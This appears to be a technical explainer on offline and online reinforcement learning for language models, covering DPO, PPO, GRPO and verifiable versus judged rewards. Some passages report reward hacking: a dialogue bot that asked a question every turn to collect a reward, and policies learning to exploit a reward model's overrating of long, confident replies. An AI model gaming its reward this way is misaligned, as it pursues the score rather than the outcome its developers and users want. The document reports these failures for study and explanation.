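# Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Tasks Without a Checkable Answer

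## What are offline and online reinforcement learning, and what makes a reward non-verifiable?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training. By then the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus (pre-training) and, usually, to imitate example replies that people wrote (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning requires a score for each reply and a rule for turning scores into changes in the model's weights, but no examples to imitate.

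Offline reinforcement learning trains a model on a fixed set of replies that developers collect and judge before training starts, while online reinforcement learning scores new replies that the model generates as it learns. In either case, the reward is verifiable if a program can check the reply, as with a sum or a piece of code, and non-verifiable if scoring it requires somebody's judgement or a stand-in for that judgement, as with a condolence letter. Developers often use online training for mathematics and offline training for chat, though neither pairing is required.

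### The objective

A user's input is the prompt, x, and the model's output is the response, y. A language model generates a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. This probability distribution, π(y | x), is the policy. The term comes from older work on robots and games. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy as a distribution over actions given the state. In a single exchange with a chatbot, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends when the reward arrives.

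The reward, r(x, y), is a number attached to a response. Most training does not maximise the reward alone. The usual objective has a second term:

maximise E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E stands for the average over training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy, π. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses y sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that were improbable under π_ref.

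The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two replies a probability of one half each, and one reply earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. With β = 1, the best policy under this objective produces the better reply about 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

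Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for using this penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of response on which a learned reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. The concern about accuracy mostly disappears when the reward is a fixed rule, since a rule that compares numbers works as well on strange responses as on familiar ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes that argument and removes the penalty by setting β to zero, which also saves the memory and computation the reference model would need. Two systems for mathematics with software tools, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also omit the penalty, in AgentMath's case to encourage exploration.

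The Chinese company DeepSeek took a middle course with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It kept the penalty but set β to a very small 0.001, and it replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Replacing the reference loosens the constraint considerably, because the policy is penalized only for how far it has moved since the last replacement.

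### What a program can check

To check a model's answer for the sum of the real solutions of an equation, the trainer needs to store only one number. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the trainer can run the program against a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook, uses these two cases to define reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had the same two checks plus a format component that required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, checked answers with a toolkit that recognises equivalent forms, such as 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5.

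Suppose a user writes that their father died on Tuesday and that they have to speak at the funeral but cannot get past the first line. A program can check that the reply is in the right language, stays under 200 words, and mentions the right parent, and that any helpline number matches a directory. Neither these checks nor a longer list of them can determine whether the reply is kind, whether it offers advice too soon, or whether this user wanted a draft or a question about their father. There is also no stored answer to compare the reply with, because two excellent replies might not share a sentence.

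People do not fully settle such questions either, because they disagree about which response is better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare responses for InstructGPT, its model for following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that those who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed about 77% of the time. That is enough agreement to learn from, but it leaves roughly a quarter of the judgements in dispute among people who had read detailed instructions for the task.

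A non-verifiable reward is a score for a quality that no fixed check can settle. The term describes the reward, not the subject of the task. Many mathematics problems have non-verifiable rewards if the only available check is answer matching, so Lanchantin and colleagues removed proof problems from their training data. They also removed multiple-choice problems, because a model can earn the reward by picking an option without any useful reasoning. Conversely, they suspect that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular benchmarks of general helpfulness, contain a fair number of prompts about mathematics and code.

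Still, most requests to a general assistant look more like writing a funeral speech than solving an equation. Of the prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% were open-ended generation, 11.2% were brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. Closed question answering, where the answer is in a supplied text, made up 2.6%.

Many tasks have both verifiable and non-verifiable qualities. In a worked solution for a struggling student, a program can check the final answer but not how well the solution teaches. Training runs can also combine both kinds of reward. The second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used rules to score reasoning prompts and learned scores for general ones. Lanchantin and colleagues put both kinds in the same batch, so a single update used right-or-wrong marks for mathematics and graded scores for chat.

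### Turning preferences into a score

When no checker exists, the reward may come from an AI judge (a language model that grades responses in words), or from a judge that follows a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). The standard choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score any response. RLHF uses comparisons because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written examples.

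The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. If the preferred response is y_w (for winner) and the other is y_l (for loser), it gives the probability of that preference as

P( y_w beats y_l ) = exp(r_w) / ( exp(r_w) + exp(r_l) ) = σ( r_w − r_l )

where r_w and r_l are the two scores and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give 73%. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r_w − r_l), averaged over the recorded comparisons. With those two scores the loss is 0.31 if people did prefer the higher-scored response and 1.31 if they preferred the other one, so mistakes dominate the average.

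OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model by taking a fine-tuned language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each prompt provided between 6 and 36 pairs of responses to compare.

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 0.9 means nothing by itself. (OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.) The formula also assumes that each response has the same score for everybody. If half of all users want a blunt reply and half want a gentle one, the best it can do is score the two replies equally, which matches neither group's preference.

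### The DPO update

Early RLHF first fit a reward model, then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss could replace both stages, a method they called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Its derivation is short enough to follow in full.

Begin with the KL-regularised objective. For any reward, it has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

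The optimal policy π_opt multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The 73% in the two-reply example comes from this formula. No policy does better because the objective for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt.

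The trouble is that Z(x) sums over every possible response, and nobody can compute it. So rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What is left expresses the probability of a human choice through the policy and the reference alone. Put the trainable policy π in place of π_opt, and write Δ(y) for the log-ratio log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). Making the recorded choices as probable as possible then means minimising

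L = −log σ( β · Δ(y_w) − β · Δ(y_l) )

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred response is then about 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55. The policy has made some progress on this pair, since the margin was 0 and the loss about 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy was equal to the reference.

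The next update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor β · σ(−margin), here about 0.043, scales the update. If the two log-ratios were swapped, so that the policy favoured the rejected response, the factor would be about 0.057. Pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly therefore change the model's weights more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could badly degrade the model's output.

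The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same loss of 0.55 as +2 and −1, even though in the first case the preferred response has become less probable than it was at the start. The loss also doesn't depend on who wrote the two responses. They can come from the policy, an older model, or a different company's model, which makes DPO convenient to run on a stored file of preference pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues count this as an advantage, but they also name a drawback, which is that no theoretical guarantee connects a falling DPO loss to a rising expected reward.

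Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of taste. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as free of reinforcement learning, while the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, classifies it as "Offline RL". *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) suggests that the distinction between online and offline learning matters more in practice than the one between reinforcement and supervised learning, because an online policy's responses can drift far from the original data.

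### The PPO and GRPO updates

Policy-gradient algorithms optimize the objective more directly. They generate responses, score them, then raise the probability of those that scored higher than expected and lower the probability of those that scored lower. A response's advantage is its score minus the expected score. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a second network, called the value function, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. For each token, it computes the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the response was generated, and it clips the benefit of pushing that ratio too far from 1. With a clipping range of 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good response brings no further benefit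 once the token is 1.2 times as probable as it was when generated. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, using the reward model's score as the reward and adding a KL penalty on every token.

The value function is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train well because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

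Suppose a reward model scores four replies to the grieving user 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0. Training raises the probability of every token in the third reply with a weight of 0.4 and lowers the probability of every token in the first with a weight of 0.3, while the fourth reply has no effect. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, which suits a reward model whose scores are meaningful only relative to each other. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that this way of computing advantages suits such reward models.

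DeepSeek's original formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the advantages become roughly −1.2, −0.4, 1.6 and 0. According to the textbook, the division helps with calibration, because a response that stands out on a hard prompt with a low average can still produce a useful update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every response is right or nearly every response is wrong.

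*What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the objection with a group of eight that splits seven to one. The standard deviation is 0.33 for that group and 0.5 for an even split, so dividing by it scales up advantages about 1.5 times as much in the lopsided group as in the even one. The objection is easy to overstate, though, because the advantages in the lopsided group still have a smaller total absolute value, about 5.3 against 8.

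When the reward is a learned score, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Suppose the four replies score 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. They are nearly tied, and the differences may well be noise in the reward model. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation still gives them advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, about as large as those from the group with real differences. A right-or-wrong checker cannot produce this effect. If it gives all four replies the same mark, their advantages are zero and the prompt drops out of the update.

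*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division and a second one, by response length. Under the original formula, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. In the paper's experiments with a small Qwen model, Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers substantially shorter. Lanchantin and colleagues also leave out both divisions, and their version of GRPO is the one that gives −0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.

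The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because it calculates a response's advantage entirely by comparison with other responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question for *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while the Qwen2.5 team sampled 8. DPO needs two responses per prompt.

### From offline to online by degrees

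Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range between offline and online training with s, the number of updates the trainer makes before refreshing the copy of the model that generates the responses.

At s = ∞, the copy never changes. The starting model generates every response before the first update, and training is offline. At s = 1, the copy receives the latest weights after every update, and training is fully online. At s = 10, it generates the responses for ten updates before receiving the latest weights. Over a run of 1,000 updates, the responses would come from one version of the model at s = ∞, 1,000 versions at s = 1 and 100 at s = 10. Values between the extremes are semi-online, and Lanchantin and colleagues tried s = 100, 10 and 5 to see how much it matters that responses come from recent weights. A larger s is practical because the generating machines can produce all the responses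 for an interval in parallel, without waiting for the trainer.

The loss and the value of s can be chosen separately, at least for DPO. DPO was designed for stored pairs, but it also works well at s = 1. For example, OAIF, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, samples two responses from the current model at each step, uses another language model to pick the better one, and applies the DPO loss to the resulting pair. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at s = 1, arguing that PPO's justification for reusing slightly old responses does not carry over to an advantage that covers the whole response.

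The judgements behind the reward can be old even when s is small. InstructGPT's policy generated its own responses throughout the PPO stage, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. But most of the human comparisons used to train its reward model were of responses from earlier, supervised models.

This is one reason the literature uses "online" and "offline" inconsistently. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) counts RLHF as online only if each round collects new preferences on responses from the current policy and refits the reward. In the offline case, the fitted model never influences the data. By that definition, InstructGPT's PPO stage would not be online. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the field has no unified definition and that some researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward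 model as offline. An earlier survey, *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), lists PPO among the offline algorithms because production systems often train on buffered feedback and redeploy only occasionally.

The more common convention, which *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* also adopts, treats the reward model as part of the environment. Under this convention, a run is online if the reward model scores the policy's own new responses during training, regardless of when the reward model itself was trained. The number s measures online training in this sense.

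### Offline and off-policy

People also confuse "offline" with "off-policy", but the terms mean different things. A response is on-policy if the current version of the policy being trained generated it. Any other response is off-policy, including one the same model generated a few updates ago.

Levine and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reinforcement learning by how the training data is collected. In classic online learning, the current policy collects the data for its own next update. In classic off-policy learning, each new version of the policy adds its samples to a buffer that keeps those from all earlier versions. In offline learning, the data set is complete before training begins and may come from an unknown source, and the policy interacts with the environment only after training ends.

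Offline training is off-policy almost by definition, because even if the starting model wrote all the responses, they stop being on-policy after the first update. Online training is not always on-policy either. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each round of generation produced 8,192 responses, which the trainer split into 16 batches and used for 16 successive updates. Only the first of those updates was strictly on-policy. By Lanchantin and colleagues' measure, s = 16, which would make the most famous example of online training semi-online. This is accepted in practice because the responses are never more than a few updates old, and the clipped ratio in PPO and GRPO is designed to correct for that small gap.

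If an online policy develops a bad habit during training, its next responses will show the habit and the scorer can mark them down, even if they arrive a few updates late. An offline policy that develops the same habit gets no such correction, because the responses it trains on were all collected before the habit existed. Levine and colleagues report that many standard algorithms can learn from off-policy data but often fail to learn effectively from offline data alone.

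### Two independent distinctions

Offline and online training can each use verifiable or non-verifiable rewards, and developers have used all four combinations. The Qwen2.5 team reversed the usual pairing within one model by using verifiable rewards offline and non-verifiable rewards online. It began with offline DPO for mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and instruction following. It checked solutions by answer matching and code execution, and built about 150,000 pairs with a passing solution as preferred and a failing one as rejected. Then it ran GRPO online against a reward model trained on criteria such as helpfulness, relevance and harmlessness.

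The team reasoned that objective tasks have standard answers but are hard for a reward model to assess, so it prepared reliable training signals for them in advance. The reward model was better at judging subtle differences in quality between open-ended replies, so the team used it online for those. A month later, DeepSeek published the opposite arrangement for mathematics, using a checker during online training.

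| | Verifiable reward | Non-verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*: DPO on stored pairs of passing and failing solutions in mathematics and code | Rafailov and colleagues: DPO on stored preferences between summaries and between dialogue replies |
| **Online** | *DeepSeek-R1*: GRPO for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with answer matching and code tests as the reward | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*: PPO for InstructGPT, with a reward model fitted to human rankings |

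## Why was offline training so often chosen for dialogue and other subjective rewards?

The most direct way to train a chatbot online is to let it talk to people and update it on how they react. This is slow, expensive and risky, and those problems were the early reason for training dialogue models offline. Replacing people with a reward model avoids most of them, but the policy can then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For several years, training on stored judgements looked safer, and after DPO appeared it was also much cheaper.

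### The trouble with live conversations

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) hosted more than 40 chatbots on a website over several months and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have used that much data in less than two rounds of training. Explicit ratings were even scarcer. The site had buttons for voting a reply up or down, and the researchers asked people to use them, but people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

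A computer can simulate a board game exactly, so a system can learn the game by playing it millions of times. A chatbot's environment is the person it is talking to, and no program reproduces that person exactly. A second language model can play the user, but then the policy learns what works with that model rather than with people.

Training a chatbot live on conversations with users can also lead to public failures. Jaques and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which in 2016 was producing pro-Hitler messages within 24 hours. If every update goes straight to users, developers can't test the new version first. Offline training lets them inspect the data before training and the model before release.

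A reward model gets around much of this. It scores thousands of replies an hour, and the policy can train without being exposed to the public. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's policy online in this way in 2022, so offline training was never universal for chat. But online training can steer the policy towards replies that the reward model overrates. If long, confident replies score too well, the policy learns to produce more of them, and their high scores push it further in the same direction, which is how over-optimisation starts. DPO on stored pairs uses no new scores, so it cannot reinforce a reward model's errors in this way, though it still learns any bias in the stored judgements.

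### Eight rewards from one log

In a larger version of the experiment, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) extended the log to 46,061 pairs and removed 882 that contained profanities, invalid input or single-character replies. People are abusive in logged conversations too, but offline training lets someone delete the abuse before the model learns from it.

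Because votes were so rare, the researchers looked for signs of approval in the conversations themselves. They wrote 30 candidate rewards based on psychologists' findings about good conversation. Some measured the user's reaction, such as positive sentiment or laughter (in the 2019 version, the number of times "ha" appeared in the user's reply). Others measured the bot's behaviour, such as asking questions or avoiding repetition, or how similar the two speakers' words were.

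They then checked which of these scores were higher for replies that users had voted up, and kept eight. Conversation length, which earlier work had treated as a sign of engagement, was not higher for those replies. Because the team trained on a fixed log, they could invent rewards after the conversations had ended and train a separate bot on each one. Live training would have required new conversations for every new reward.

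### Extrapolation error

The team started from Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates a value Q(s, a) for choosing token a when the conversation so far is s. The value stands for all the reward still to come, and training moves it towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation after the new token, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The maximum runs over every possible next token a′, and these chatbots had a vocabulary of 20,000. Most of those tokens never follow s′ in the log, so their values are guesses.

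Taking the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high. If all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of 8 estimates, a typical number of actions for a video game, is on average about 1.4 standard deviations too high. With 20,000 tokens, it is about 4 standard deviations too high. The update then copies this error into the estimated value of the previous token, and repeated updates spread it back through the sentence.

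During offline training, the policy never tries out its responses with users, so it gets no feedback to correct a token value that it overestimates. This leads to extrapolation error, where the policy comes to favor responses that the data does not cover, because the data has no examples that would lower their inflated values.

When Jaques and colleagues trained a bot with plain Q-learning on the log, it asked a question in every turn and used the maximum number of tokens each time. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" The constant questions are reward hacking, because asking questions was one of the rewarded behaviors. The garbled wording is extrapolation error, because the log contained no such sentences and so no human responses to them. Offline training therefore does not rule out reward hacking, which occurred here with a hand-written reward and a fixed log.

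### What the penalty fixed and what it did not

The researchers made two main changes. One was a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the original language model. For each token, the penalty added log p(a | s) − log π(a | s) to the reward, where p is the original model and π is the trained policy. If the original model gives a word a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the policy gives it one half, this term is about −8.5. A word that makes no sense in context is therefore worth using only if its expected reward is very large.

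The other change made the value estimates pessimistic. The team ran the value network several times with dropout, which switches off a different random part of the network each time, and used the lowest result. For a familiar reply, the runs might give 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, so the estimate would be 1.9, just below their average. For an unfamiliar reply, they might give 0.5, 2.5 and 4.0, so the estimate would be 0.5, far below their average.

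Eighty people recruited online talked to the trained bots for at least six turns each and gave 600 sets of ratings on seven-point scales.

| Bot | Quality | Sum of five ratings | Positive reactions drawn from users (standardised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model, no reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.30 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.23 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
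| Softened Q-learning with KL penalty | 1.98 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The softened version replaces the hard maximum with a smoother function, which reduces overestimation. Both bots with the penalty did significantly better than the other offline methods, but people still preferred the original language model, which had no reinforcement learning. The bot that drew the most positive reactions scored about two thirds of a point lower on quality than the model it started from.

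Jaques and colleagues attribute part of this to repetition, and suspect that the small log led the bots to settle on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards. They also concede that their rewards probably do not cover everything that makes a conversation good. When they trained bots on one reward at a time, the reward for avoiding repetition gave the best sum of ratings, 15.48. This is slightly below the original model's, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The experiment gave good evidence that offline training needs a KL penalty, but only weak evidence that it improves conversation.

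### Implicit language Q-learning

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) makes a more general argument for offline reinforcement learning in dialogue. Supervised fine-tuning can use existing conversations, but it imitates them whether or not they served the developer's goal. Online reinforcement learning can optimize for any goal, but in a task with several turns it needs people or simulated users throughout training. Offline reinforcement learning can optimize for any goal using conversations developers already have.

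Offline training can also, in principle, do better than the conversations it learned from by combining the good parts of different ones. Their example is a data set of film reviews, with a reward for positive sentiment. Reviews that begin "The movie was" are usually positive and those that begin "The movie wasn't" are usually negative, but the most positive reviews begin "The movie wasn't". A method that scores openings by their average outcome will avoid "The movie wasn't", while one that scores them by their best continuation will choose it and then continue well.

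Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) estimates the value of the best continuation without taking a maximum over tokens absent from the data. Besides Q-values for tokens, it learns a value, V, for each point in the text, using an asymmetric squared error. Suppose the data contains two continuations from the same point, with values of 0 and 10. An ordinary squared error puts V at the average, 5. If the error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, V settles at 9. The estimate approaches the best outcome in the data but cannot exceed it. A further loss term lowers the Q-values of tokens that do not appear in the data.

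ILQL does not train a new policy with these values. It takes a model fine-tuned on the data in the ordinary way, π_data, and adjusts its probabilities as it writes:

π(a | s) ∝ π_data(a | s) · exp( k · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

With k = 1, a token whose Q-value is 1 above V becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token whose Q-value equals V. This reweighting has the same form as the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

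ILQL had a larger advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the data suited the goal poorly. In one test, a model asked questions to identify a hidden image and lost a point for every turn in which the image remained unclear. ILQL and fine-tuning scored about the same (−5.21 and −5.25) because the human questioners in the data were already near their best. Snell and colleagues then added a penalty for questions that drew a "yes" or "no" answer, which were common in the data. Fine-tuning fell to −10.85, fine-tuning on only the best dialogues scored −7.48, and ILQL scored −5.57.

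They also trained models on 4 million Reddit comments, with rewards for avoiding toxicity and for attracting upvotes. ILQL got a perfect score for avoiding toxicity, while fine-tuning on only the non-toxic comments occasionally produced a toxic one. But an automatic filter supplied the toxicity reward, and a trained classifier predicted the upvotes in the evaluation. The image game also used a simulated partner for testing. Offline training removed the need for a stand-in for people during learning, but not during evaluation.

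### DPO and the division of labour

ILQL needed three networks during training and two to generate text, and its training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. DPO, published the following year, was simpler to run, but it treats each response as a single choice and so lacks ILQL's planning across turns.

Meta used DPO for Llama 3, a family of models released in 2024. It had also explored online algorithms such as PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. That finding has had a lot of influence on whether people choose offline training for subjective tasks, though it does not quite address that question. IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, so a higher score is not evidence of better advice or better prose.

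Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI made a more detailed comparison in *Tülu 3*. They trained a reward model on a set of preference pairs, ran PPO against it, and compared the result with DPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower on average and used roughly 14 times as much machine time, taking about 28 hours on two machines while DPO took about 4 hours on one.

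The team said it had not tuned the reward model and that more work might have improved PPO. It chose DPO for its efficiency and because it is hard to tell in advance whether a reward model will be good to train against. In an earlier trial, different settings of one DPO variant produced averages from 46.8 to 57.3, while two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5. When settings alone change the average that much, a small gap between algorithms is weak evidence that one is better. Chat is also a small part of the average, because only one of the suite's twelve scores, AlpacaEval, measures the general quality of open-ended replies.

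*Tülu 3* then used PPO for its last stage, on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following whose answers a program could check. Adding the reward model's scores to the checker's marks made the results worse. The recipe therefore used offline training for preferences and online training for verifiable rewards. For the smallest model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.4% to 33.5%, and the online stage added only one more point.

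Neither Llama 3 nor *Tülu 3* relied on an old dataset of other models' responses, though. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared responses from recent models, and DPO trained mainly on the newest batch of comparisons. Meta also used a reward model to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 new responses per prompt for supervised fine-tuning. This is close to semi-online training with very long intervals.

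Lambert and colleagues refreshed their data only once, just before DPO began, by sampling one response from their own fine-tuned model for some prompts. They found that including pairs containing these responses improved the results. They call the pairs on-policy, but the DPO stage was still offline. Both teams avoided the weakest version of offline training, in which the stored responses look nothing like what the model would write.

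### Chat enters the online stage

The division between offline chat and online mathematics has since weakened. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute's next recipe, from December 2025, which includes general chat in the online stage alongside mathematics, code and instruction following. Chat makes up about a fifth of the prompts (21,387 of 104,869) for the version that reasons before answering and 29% for the version that answers directly.

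An AI judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gives each chat response a score between 0 and 1. The judge compares the response with a reference answer if one exists, and otherwise scores it on general quality alone. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, and Ettinger and colleagues report that removing the penalty did not cause over-optimisation or instability.

That result is surprising compared with the experience of Jaques and colleagues, but the two cases are not very similar. A program checked the answers to four fifths of the reasoning model's prompts. Even the "general chat" prompts were less subjective than you might expect from the name. A third were exam questions with objective answers, and another third came from a collection for which the team had extracted reference answers. The remaining 7,129, about 7% of all the prompts, came from real conversations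 between users and chatbots, and these are the most likely to have had no reference answer.

*Olmo 3* also kept its DPO stage and made it more offline than before. For the reasoning model, a large Qwen model generated the preferred response in each of 200,000 pairs and a much smaller Qwen model generated the rejected one, so neither came from Olmo. Offline training also still takes less compute. In the online stage for the 32-billion-parameter model, generating responses took about five times as much compute as learning from them, and the part of the system that updates the weights spent 75% of its time waiting.

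*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek writes rubrics, and the policy itself judges responses against them. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge as well as to answer, which DeepSeek reports requires only a small amount of human annotation. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but a model that judges its own responses may miss a flaw for the same reason it produced it.

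DeepSeek uses this reward to train specialist models with GRPO, then combines more than ten of them into one final model through on-policy distillation, in which the final model generates its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek's previous recipe. The final model therefore learns from fresh responses, but the rewards affect it only through the specialists.

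Rubrics have also brought online training to creative writing and other long-form work, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). The old worry about learned rewards remains, though. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the judge's quality.

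## Why did online training take hold first where answers can be checked?

When a maths problem has a known answer, a few lines of code can mark a response by comparing two numbers. This makes online training much simpler than it is for chat, because the code can mark as many new responses as the policy can produce, and the marks don't get worse as the policy changes.

### Sample, check, reinforce

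The trainer takes a question with a stored answer, has the current policy write several solutions, for example 16, and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.125, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125. The update makes every token in the two correct solutions more likely, and the policy then solves similar questions slightly more often.

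The model can learn to solve a problem without being shown how, as long as it occasionally succeeds. If it solves a question 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one success. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, the question contributes nothing to the update, so the most useful questions are hard ones that the model can sometimes solve.

Comparing a final answer with a stored one also stays accurate as the policy changes. Even if training leads the policy to write solutions ten times as long, or to use a method that appears in no textbook, checking a final answer of 12 against a stored 12 is no harder. A reward model, by contrast, is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, which is one reason RLHF uses a KL penalty.

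Marking also takes very little work, since one stored answer can be used to mark any number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million marked responses. A person spending a minute on each would need about 44 working years.

A slow checker is much less useful for online training, though, because training has to wait for its results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that evaluation took so long for software engineering tasks that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them, and that R1 showed no great improvement over the company's previous model on those tasks.

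### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek demonstrated this approach in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained directly from the base model using rule-based rewards, without supervised fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American math competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words associated with checking work, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common, although the reward covered only the final answer and the format. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

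DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It had observed that these models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. The second follows from the first, because a reward model needs retraining once the policy has learned to exploit it.

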